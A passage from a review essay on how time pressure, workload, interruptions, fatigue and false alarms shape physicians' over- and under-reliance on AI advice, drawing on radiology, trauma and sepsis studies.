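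The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI, while the display alone made no significant difference. But in 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

Mastrianni and colleagues' counts also let us calculate the two reliance rates for participants who had already answered when the recommendation appeared. Participants switched in 15 of the 66 decisions where their answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, a relative AI reliance of 23%. They kept their answer in 29 of the 31 decisions where it was right and the recommendation was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 94%. These clinicians under-relied on the AI much more than they over-relied on it.

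This result agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that people who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it when they have little time to reconsider. But expertise could also explain the result, as could distrust of an unfamiliar system. Twelve participants reported ignoring the recommendations altogether, some because they did not know how the AI was trained.

Participants who had not yet made up their minds may have been easier to mislead. In 12 decisions, participants gave their first answer only after a wrong recommendation had appeared, and six of those answers were wrong. Twelve decisions are far too few to draw a conclusion from, though it would make sense for advice to have more influence on someone who has not yet chosen an answer.

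It is puzzling that accuracy improved so much with so few switches. Part of the improvement seems to have come before the recommendations appeared. Among final answers that participants chose while the recording was still playing, when the two displays were identical, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations, against 55% in the cases with the display alone. Participants later corrected some early mistakes, which raised the 64% by removing those mistakes from the count, but there were only 16 such corrections. Chance or differences between the cases probably account for some of the rest, so the benefit of the recommendations is less certain than the odds ratio suggests.

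### When should the AI speak up?

Mastrianni and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and time that affects the AI as well as the physician. Software that reads an X-ray has the whole image before the physician opens it. In a trauma room, the information arrives piece by piece, and the AI receives it no sooner than the team does. A recommendation is more likely to be right if it comes later, when the AI has more information, but by then the team may already have decided what to do.

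Participants in the experiment gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before the physical examination findings. They later changed their answers in only 11% of decisions. A recommendation given only after all the evidence was available therefore often came too late to affect the decision, even though it came within two minutes.

An image-reading tool can have the same problem if its result takes time to arrive. Suppose a physician looks at a chest X-ray on the portable machine's screen, decides the tube is fine and turns to the next patient. If the AI's measurement reaches the hospital's image system three minutes later, the physician may never see it. Such delays would cause under-reliance no matter how well the physician judged the advice they did see.

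Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 19 emergency and surgical physicians about what such a display should contain. Seventeen wanted it to show the recommended treatment, but only three wanted information about how well the model performed. That preference makes sense, because a physician treating an injured child has little time to read accuracy statistics. But physicians need to know how often the tool is wrong to judge how much weight to give it, so they would have to learn this beforehand.

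Some participants expected real emergencies to differ from the experiment. One surgical resident said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." Others worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation. The experiment was an anonymous online exercise with no such consequences, so it may underestimate how often junior doctors would defer to the AI in front of a team.

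### Negotiating with advice about sepsis

Three further studies took place in intensive care and concerned the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure, which physicians treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). None of these studies varied how much time physicians had or used an AI that reads images.

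Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive care clinicians who thought aloud while making treatment decisions for patients from real records, with recommendations from an existing AI model. Some clinicians always ignored the AI, some accepted part of its advice in every decision, and others took or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group did what the researchers call negotiating, which meant deciding which parts of a recommendation to follow, adjust or postpone. For example, a physician might give the suggested fluids now but wait an hour before starting the vasopressor. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with it.

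Negotiation is hard to capture with the two reliance rates, because they count each recommendation as either accepted or rejected and require a known right answer, which most sepsis decisions don't have. Negotiating takes time because the physician has to consider each part of the recommendation separately. If time pressure led physicians to accept or reject whole recommendations instead of negotiating, an experiment that recorded only agreement might miss the change.

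Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked what kinds of information besides a recommendation would be useful. They developed eight kinds, including unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done for similar patients, and had 25 physicians think aloud as they used them on complex sepsis cases. Some kinds helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, and others led them to consider alternatives. The physicians found information more valuable when it fitted what they were trying to do at that moment and added to what they already knew.

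This suggests another reason why busy physicians might ignore AI. If a tool's output mostly repeats what they already know, reading it takes time and rarely changes anything. Skipping it would then usually be sensible, though the physician would miss the few cases in which it added something useful.

Thinking aloud, however, is a poor way to study haste. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) that having to talk adds mental effort and can change how people approach a task. They instead recorded where physicians looked. Nineteen intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. In each of six cases, the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw an AI's recommendation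 with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Some recommendations were deliberately dangerous.

The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per case, against 704 when it was safe. The average fixation lasted at least 0.135 seconds, so the 258 extra fixations add up to at least 35 seconds of looking. The final vasopressor doses were also much further from the AI's advice when it was unsafe. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong and spent time on it.

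It is unclear whether they spent that time on the explanations, which drew 94 fixations each in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones. The study was too small to rule out a real difference. The explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them more closely might not have helped.

The doctors spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case, so they could spare 35 seconds. A doctor with two other patients deteriorating might not have that time. But the unsafe doses were extreme by design, and an experienced doctor may be able to reject a tenfold overdose at a glance. Haste would more plausibly do harm with moderately wrong advice, which the experiment did not include.

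### What a hurried physician would probably do with an X-ray

In the treatment studies, intensive care and trauma clinicians resisted AI advice fairly often, but they may respond differently to a tool that reads images. They are experts in choosing treatments, while many have much less training in reading X-rays and so have more reason to defer to software that does it. The trauma recommendations also arrived after most participants had answered, whereas a measurement can already be on an X-ray when a clinician first looks at it.

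In the laboratory, time pressure increased reliance under certain conditions. An overlay showing that a tube is far too high meets those conditions, since unaided readers recognised only 52% of such tubes. An unlabelled heatmap that appears after the doctor has reached a diagnosis meets fewer of them, and time pressure could well reduce reliance on it.

Whether more reliance on AI would harm critically ill patients depends on how accurate the AI is for them. These patients often have to lie flat for their X-rays, which makes the images harder for both physicians and software to read. The AI that Nakamura and colleagues tested found 61% of all pneumothoraces on such images and only 45% of the small ones. A physician who took a missing heatmap as an all-clear would miss more than a third of the pneumothoraces on these images.

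The experiments also included far more abnormal images than a hospital would see. Almost half of the tubes in Novak and colleagues' study were in the wrong place, compared with about 15% in practice. The proportion of abnormal images affects how far a physician should trust an alert. In Nakamura and colleagues' main data, a quarter of the lungs had a pneumothorax, and the AI gave a false alarm for 5.7% of those without one. At that prevalence, about 78% of its alerts are right. If only 5% of lungs had a pneumothorax, 36% of alerts would be right, and the chance of a pneumothorax in a lung the AI had not flagged would fall from 12% to 2%.

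In a ward where the condition is rare, a hurried doctor would therefore do best to check the alerts and accept most of the all-clears, as with the red and green frames in the luggage experiment. The 2% that are missed would be errors of omission, and the doctor would see little sign of them during an ordinary shift.

Physicians could use their time better if they knew which images the AI is more likely to misread. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared an AI with one emergency physician on 920 patients and found that the two made partly different mistakes. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that, on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, the AI was more accurate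 on the easier images and physicians were more accurate on the harder ones. Having the AI read first and pass the cases it was unsure about to physicians gave better results than either the physicians or the AI alone.

The researchers calculated that result from separate readings by physicians and the AI, so no physician followed the scheme during a night shift. The scheme would save time only if physicians left the easy images to the AI, and it would be safe only if the AI flagged the cases it was likely to get wrong. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' trial rated their wrong diagnoses as highly likely, so a scheme that relied on the AI's confidence would not have passed those patients on to a physician.

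## How do caseload, fatigue and the work of checking affect reliance in everyday practice?

In everyday radiology, time pressure comes from a list of patients to get through before the shift ends. New scans arrive, colleagues phone with questions, and spending longer on one image leaves less time for the others or makes the radiologist finish late.

In *Attention Was All It Needed. Now It's Taking Ours*, an essay on radiology, Kim (2026) distinguishes the ability to recognise an AI's error from the capacity (the time and attention) to look for it. Kim expects physicians who lack this capacity to accept too much of the AI's output. But hurried physicians may also ignore the AI, as several field studies and reports from practice describe.

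### Disagreements that radiologists had no time to settle

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital worked with AI. The researchers observed them for ten months from January 2019 and documented over 1,000 cases, but did not vary how much time the radiologists had. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, which disagreed with them more often than not.

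Breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The AI marked suspicious spots on the mammogram, including many that the radiologists had already judged harmless. They usually glanced at these again and dismissed them, and one radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

Chest radiologists also had heavy workloads, but they took the time to investigate the AI's marks on CT scans of the lungs. They zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up earlier scans. They regularly changed their diagnosis as a result. One radiologist set a case aside when the AI's results failed to load, and reluctantly finished the report without them.

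Time pressure alone therefore can't explain why the breast radiologists ignored their tool. One difference is that the chest radiologists' tool helped with their main difficulty. A lung image contains hundreds of small white circles that could be nodules, and these radiologists worried about overlooking a real one, so it was useful to have candidates pointed out. The breast radiologists worried more about whether a spot they had already seen was malignant, and a mark with no explanation did little to help them decide.

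The third department used AI to estimate children's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists there did only seven or eight of these assessments a day alongside their other work. They rarely changed their estimate when the AI disagreed, because they could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook pictures. More time would probably not have helped them much.

It is uncertain whether the breast radiologists relied too little on the AI, because the researchers had no long-term records of patient outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. Following the AI might have spared her the extra tests. But one radiologist said they couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the software marked nothing suspicious. Under such a rule, a correct all-clear from the AI can't change the decision,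 however much time the radiologist has.

The tools dated from 2019 or earlier, and a more accurate one might have persuaded the breast radiologists to look harder.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms increase the time and effort needed to check AI advice, because each one has to be examined and turns up nothing. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports an example from Azeem Alam, a London radiologist who spoke on a panel in April 2026. A lung CT tool marked nine false nodules for each real one it found, and the clinical director wanted the radiologists to explain why each false mark was wrong. The radiologists ended up ignoring the tool altogether.

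Checking takes more time per new nodule than the nine-to-one ratio of false to real marks suggests, because the radiologist will already have found some of the real nodules. Suppose the tool makes 50 marks, of which five are real, and the radiologist has already seen four of those five. Checking the other 46 marks at 30 seconds each would take 23 minutes and could reveal only one new nodule.

A radiologist who dismisses all 46 marks without looking at them is right about 45 of them, or 98%. Yet relative AI reliance is zero, because the radiologist rejected the AI's advice in the only case where following it would have helped. Whether finding that nodule is worth 23 minutes of checking depends on how likely it is to be cancer and on what the radiologist would otherwise do with the time. The check may well be worthwhile on a quiet day, but it may not be when there is a long list of urgent scans.

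Having to justify each disagreement with the AI adds to the work of checking it. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the AI's false positives. Some institutions also keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images, and radiologists may look more culpable if they miss something the AI detected.

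These demands could also cause over-reliance. If a radiologist has to write a paragraph to reject a mark but only a line to recommend a follow-up scan, recommending the scan is quicker. The patient then has a scan that the radiologist would have considered unnecessary with more time. In Alam's account, the radiologists instead stopped using the tool, which they could do because they didn't have to respond to it. According to Alam, 35% of AI radiology tools go unused 18 months after the contract.

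### More patients or more alerts?

Hospital software issued warnings long before it read images, so records of these older alerts can show how clinicians respond over years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, 93 of them physicians. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received over 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

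Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any given one. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. If the drop applies in full, a fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, so the clinician would accept slightly fewer reminders per visit (0.56) and dismiss about one more.

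Over a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and clinicians with a higher share of repeats accepted fewer reminders.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to how often they ignored advice. This is only weak evidence that a heavy caseload doesn't matter, because yearly totals are a crude measure of time pressure. A doctor with 2,000 visits a year who works five days a week has no more visits per working day than one with 800 who works two. The number of reminders per visit may be a better measure, because patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave the doctor less time to deal with each one. The analysis compared clinicians' averages, so it can't separate the effect of more reminders from the effect of less time.

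Doctors were also not necessarily right to accept a reminder, or under-relying on it when they rejected it. They may have had good reason to postpone a vaccination. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. One alert was a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status, which was worth doing but not at that moment.

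A better test would compare how much the same physician relies on AI in busy and quiet hours. For an image-reading tool, a hospital could record how many patients were waiting when the radiologist opened each image, what the AI found, what the radiologist reported and what later tests confirmed. The hospital would also have to record the radiologist's opinion before the AI's result appeared. Neither Lebovitz and colleagues nor Ancker and colleagues had such data.

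### Searching for an answer in a hurry

The literature search experiment by van der Vegt and colleagues varied how much time people had. The 109 participants were 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses. Each answered 16 clinical questions from memory, such as whether a patient could start nicotine replacement two days after a heart attack. They then answered the same questions using a search engine, with 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search. After each question, they rated whether they had had enough time.

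| Time pressure participants reported | Answers | Right from memory | Right after searching | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 580 | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 475 | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 598 | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Participants who felt hurried gained about a third as much from the search engine as those who did not. They corrected fewer of their wrong answers, which resembles under-reliance. They also switched more often from right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like over-reliance on whatever they had found. Neither term fits exactly, because a search engine returns documents without recommending an answer. A hurried reader may take a misleading sentence from the first article and never reach the one that contradicts it.

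The table probably exaggerates the effect of time, for two reasons. The hurried questions were slightly harder, and participants rated the time after they had searched, when those who had failed to find an answer were likely to feel they had too little. The researchers assigned the time limits at random, so comparing the 3-, 6- and 9-minute limits directly would avoid both problems.

In another respect, the experiment may understate the problem because participants had to use the search engine, and the researchers discarded 85 answers given without a search. In practice, a clinician with a full waiting room can skip the search. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite earlier research in which lack of time was the main reason clinicians gave for not using such resources.

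### Reading faster, and for longer

Ignoring the AI matters more when physicians' own readings get worse, and reading faster can make them worse. Five radiologists who read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at twice their normal speed made major misses in 16 of 60 cases, compared with 6 of 60 at their usual pace. The experiment was small and involved no AI, but the difference is large enough to affect how much a hurried radiologist should rely on an AI tool.

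Suppose an AI misses 15% of the same findings, its misses are independent of the radiologist's, and neither raises false alarms. At normal speed the radiologist misses 10%, and the AI accounts for 39% of the findings that only one of them reports. At double speed the radiologist misses 27%, and the AI's share rises to 67%. Always ignoring the AI therefore causes far more missed findings when the radiologist is hurried, which is also when it is hardest to find time to check the AI's marks.

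Evidence from ordinary work is less clear. Radiology Business reports that, in an analysis of brain and spine scans from the University of California, Davis, the error rate was 226% higher on shifts with 67 to 90 studies than on shifts with 19 or fewer. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* gives more modest figures from the same research group. The odds of an error were 1.27 times as high with higher shift volume and 1.69 times as high with weekend work.

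Longer reading times were also associated with more errors (1.18 times the odds). Slow reading is unlikely to cause errors, so this is probably because difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. Differences in scan difficulty also affect any comparison of fast and slow readings in hospital records. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, which concluded that reporting speed mattered less than other human and technical factors.

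Long shifts also seem to matter. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. It also cites rates of major discrepancies, meaning serious disagreements between a first and second reading. The rate for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight, while the rate for X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans barely changed, from 0.13% to 0.14%.

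Night work does not always bring more mistakes. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where seniors corrected emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference was not significant. The radiologists had about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital also limited them to 12 consecutive hours and gave them 24 hours of rest before a night shift. These conditions partly separated caseload from tiredness, which usually occur together.

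### Interruptions

Radiologists also lose time to interruptions. Kim cites an observational study that counted more than five an hour, which took up 18% of radiologists' working time. The radiologists initiated nearly 40% of these interruptions themselves. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites research suggesting that on-call radiologists may get an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night, or one every 10 minutes.

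Health Imaging describes an experiment in which Wynn and colleagues interrupted radiologists who were reading chest X-rays and gave them another task for 30 seconds. Accuracy fell by 17% on X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax and rose by 6% on normal ones. The interruption evidently made radiologists more likely to answer "normal", perhaps because they did not resume the search where they had left off.

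AI could help here, since its marks would still be on the image after the phone call. But a radiologist who returns to an unmarked image may take the lack of marks as a sign that the search was finished, and would make an error of omission if the AI had missed something. There is little evidence for either effect. Wynn and colleagues did not use AI, and interruptions did not increase participants' reliance on wrong alerts in the electronic prescribing experiment described earlier.

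### Tired people can be more careful

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) found that participants were more careful with an automated aid, and less prone to automation bias, when they were sleep-deprived. The participants monitored a simulated industrial process with an aid that helped them identify and manage faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake.

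However, their performance on a second task declined, which suggests that they had moved effort from that task to checking the aid. They were also more likely to do badly when they had to work without the aid again.

A tired radiologist may be unable to neglect a second task in the same way, because in a hospital that task is other patients, and neglecting them has consequences. A radiologist who is also behind schedule might therefore stop checking the tool's output, or stop using the tool. This is speculation, because the experiment did not combine sleep loss with time pressure and involved neither physicians nor medical images. But it is a reason to measure tiredness and time pressure separately, since they may push reliance in different directions.

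### AI use and burnout

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment caused by long-term stress at work. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in Chinese hospitals and found slightly more burnout among those who regularly used AI. The opposite might be expected if AI relieved radiologists of some of their work. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, 40.9% of regular users met the criteria for burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The odds were higher still among those who used AI consistently.

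The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, because it measured AI use and burnout at the same time. Radiologists may turn to AI because they are overworked. The AI users read a median of 131 images a day, against 100 for the others, and worked 45 hours a week against 40. The adjustment reduced the gap in burnout from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3, so more than half of it came from differences the researchers had measured. Unmeasured differences, such as how well each department was run, could account for some or all of the rest. Liu and colleagues also point out that the most exhausted radiologists may not have answered, and that participants reported their own AI use.

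Parikh and Lexa describe another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. That result has a similar weakness, because radiologists who found a tool exhausting may have stopped using it, leaving mostly satisfied long-term users.

Neither survey recorded how often radiologists followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice, so the surveys cannot show whether a burnt-out radiologist is more likely to accept whatever the software displays or to resent it and ignore it.

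### Does AI give radiologists more time?

If AI shortened each reading, it could reduce the time pressure that makes its advice hard to check, but the evidence that it saves time is mixed. Parikh and Lexa cite a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found a saving, but when the reviewers pooled 12 comparable studies, they found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest.

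EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that Lemke and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial AI tools for reading chest X-rays in Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read images from 1,200 patients five times, once without AI and once with each tool. Three of the five read faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. For someone who reads 100 chest X-rays a day, that is 10 to 28 minutes.

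None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. With some tools, some radiologists were worse at detecting lung nodules and fluid around the lungs than they were alone, because they reported more false positives. Four of the five radiologists still felt more confident with AI. The higher false-positive rate doesn't show how often a radiologist gave up a correct opinion, although it looks like over-reliance and the researchers raised automation bias as a concern. The study set no time limit, so it also can't show whether the radiologists would have accepted more false positives in a hurry.

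AI can also save time by writing part of the report. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of six residents and two medical students as they reported on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care in three ways. They wrote free text, filled in a template of graded findings, or corrected a template that an AI had filled in.

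| Way of reporting | Seconds per X-ray | Agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 | 0.58 |
| Blank template | 37 | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by AI | 25 | 0.71 |

(κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

The template, which needed no AI, accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. The AI's suggestions saved another 12 seconds on average, but this saving was significant only for the less experienced readers.

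A filled-in template makes it easier to agree than to disagree, because the reader can accept a finding by doing nothing but has to open a menu to change it. This might have led readers to stop examining the X-ray. They looked at it for 3.7 seconds less on average than with the blank template, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight readers, the study could easily have missed a real change.

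The readers did not accept all of the AI's answers. The AI scored 0.81 on its own, so they would have agreed with the experts more closely if they had kept its answers, and they must have changed some correct ones to wrong ones. They had no deadline, and the researchers had told them that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, which may have encouraged them to change its answers. A resident with 60 X-rays waiting might change less of the template, and with this particular AI the reports might improve.

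Heads of radiology departments seem less impressed with AI than such experiments would suggest. In a 2024 British survey, which EMJ cites in its article on the panel, more than half said AI had made no significant difference to workload and 37% said AI had increased it, so fewer than 13% can have reported a reduction.

### Where the saved time goes

Even if AI saves time, physicians may not get to spend it on checking. Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, reports concerns that radiologists will be expected to review more images because of AI. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan who describes himself as optimistic about AI, said it already requires him to make more decisions every day.

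An invented example shows how a higher quota could affect reliance. A radiologist has 100 minutes to read 100 X-rays, or 60 seconds each. With AI, an X-ray without AI marks takes 48 seconds and one with marks takes 68, because the radiologist has to check the marks. If 10% of the X-rays have marks, the average falls to 50 seconds, and the department raises the quota to 120 X-rays in the same 100 minutes. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found this pattern in reading times, with AI shortening the reading of normal chest X-rays and lengthening the reading of abnormal ones.

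On an ordinary day, the radiologist finishes exactly on time. On a day when 30% of the X-rays have marks, the 120 images take 108 minutes, eight more than are available. If the radiologist makes up those eight minutes on the marked images, each gets about 55 seconds instead of 68, less than before the department bought the AI. With the old quota of 100 images, the same mix would have taken 90 minutes, leaving ten to spare. A quota based on the average time saved therefore reduces the time for checking on days when the most images need it.

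To know how often this happens, we would need to compare the number of images departments assign before and after they introduce a tool. Neither Moriarity's account nor the article's forecast includes those data. Some evidence suggests that hospitals will be tempted to do this. Liu and colleagues report that policymakers plan to use AI to meet rising demand while the number of radiologists stays the same or grows slowly. In China, the volume of imaging data is growing 7.5 times as fast as the number of radiologists.

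Rising demand can use up the time that AI saves, even if no one sets a quota. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that on-call work increased fourfold between 2006 and 2020. A tool that saved 15% of reading time would offset only a small part of such a rise.

Some radiologists would also have a reason to fill the saved time with more cases themselves. Parikh and Lexa note that many American practices tie pay to the amount of work a radiologist completes, with little adjustment for the complexity of each case. A radiologist paid this way loses income by spending the saved minutes on a doubtful mark. And if the AI takes over the normal images, the remaining ones will be harder, so even the same number of cases would take longer to read.

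## Does ample time make reliance appropriate?

If a radiology department let its radiologists keep the time AI saved them, they would have time to check the AI's marks, but they might still follow wrong advice or reject good advice for reasons unrelated to haste. Several experiments help test this because the researchers did not deliberately hurry the participating physicians.

Few researchers state how much time participants had. Agarwal and colleagues report that they set no explicit time limit and that their 180 radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each chest X-ray case. Descriptions of most similar experiments don't mention a limit, which is weaker evidence that there was none.

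People can feel hurried even without a time limit. Most of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists worked for companies that paid them by the case, so spending longer on an X-ray lowered their hourly earnings. These experiments therefore show what physicians do when nobody rushes them, which is not quite what they would do with unlimited time and no reason to finish.

### Wrong advice without a deadline

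In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
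| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, this group was misled less than the other two, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. All three groups also gave the wrong grade for nearly a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, so they rejected some good advice too.

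Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues found a similar gap with chest X-rays, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. They gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight cases each, with the patient's history and advice from a simulated AI. When the AI drew a box around the suspicious area, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases if its advice was correct and 23.6% if it was wrong. When it showed similar images from earlier patients instead, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%.

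These results don't include readings without AI, so it is unclear how many correct diagnoses the wrong advice prevented. If the physicians would have diagnosed 70% of the wrong-advice cases correctly on their own, then their 23.6% accuracy with the advice means they still got at most about a third of the cases they would have got right alone. If they would have diagnosed only 40% correctly, they may still have got as many as 59% of those cases right.

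An experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* avoided this problem by having six breast radiologists first read 200 mammograms unaided. They then read the same mammograms with AI, and later with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, an error small enough to be plausible. According to the article, the radiologists followed the wrong ratings uncomfortably often, though six people are too few to show how common this is.

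### Cancers the AI did not mark

Researchers made up the wrong advice in those experiments, but a commercial tool's own mistakes can also mislead experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

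AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports a final analysis of 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. These misses were errors of omission, since the readers had found most of the same cancers without AI.

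The readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. The researchers suggest that this reduced search led to the missed cancers. But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too small to account for the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the cancer as before and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

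Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. In 14 other cases, the AI had marked something harmless on a normal mammogram. The readers' specificity, the share of normal mammograms they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39% in these cases, even though misleading marks should make false alarms more common. A general reluctance to recall women would explain both changes, as would a habit of taking low scores as reassurance. On one normal mammogram, the AI gave its three marks suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked an area for recall fell from six to two.

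As in the pathology experiment, no group read the images twice without AI, so some of the change may have come from the second reading. AI errors were also far more common in these cases than they would be in a screening clinic, so the experiment indicates what may happen when the AI misses a cancer, but not how often this would affect women.

### Good advice that physicians rejected

Physicians with time can also be very hard to persuade. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports an online experiment in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After seeing a simulated AI's rating of each lesion, they could change their own. The dermatologists knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time. It was wrong on five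 of the 24 lesions.

The dermatologists adopted the AI's right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they had been wrong, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They kept their own right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right on 79% of the lesions.

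The scoring makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. An answer for a malignant lesion counted as right only if the slider was above 60. If a dermatologist puts a malignant lesion at 20 and the AI puts it at 80, the dermatologist has to move to 61, more than two-thirds of the way, before the experiment counts this as accepting the advice. But a dermatologist who starts at 80 and moves only a third of the way towards a wrong AI answer of 20 is no longer counted as right. Still, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, so most of the dermatologists moved very little.

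*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) helps to show whether the AI label itself makes people cautious. In the experiment, 372 Danish primary care physicians read written cases of possible urinary tract infection and estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result. Some physicians learned that the result came from a dipstick, a common urine test, and others learned that it came from a hypothetical AI tool. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and a stated specificity of 60%.

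On average, the dipstick result moved physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points, and the AI result moved them 7.6 points less. About a third of the physicians who saw the AI result barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result.

The physicians were especially reluctant to believe the AI's negative results. If a physician puts the chance of infection at 50%, a positive result with this accuracy should raise it to 67% and a negative result should lower it to 25%, so the negative result is the stronger evidence. Physicians took this into account with the dipstick but not with the AI. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

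The experiment involved no image and did not vary how much time physicians had. But reading the word "negative" takes only a moment, so lack of time can hardly explain why so many ignored it. Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to say they were sceptical of it or did not understand how it reached its results.

### Which error costs more?

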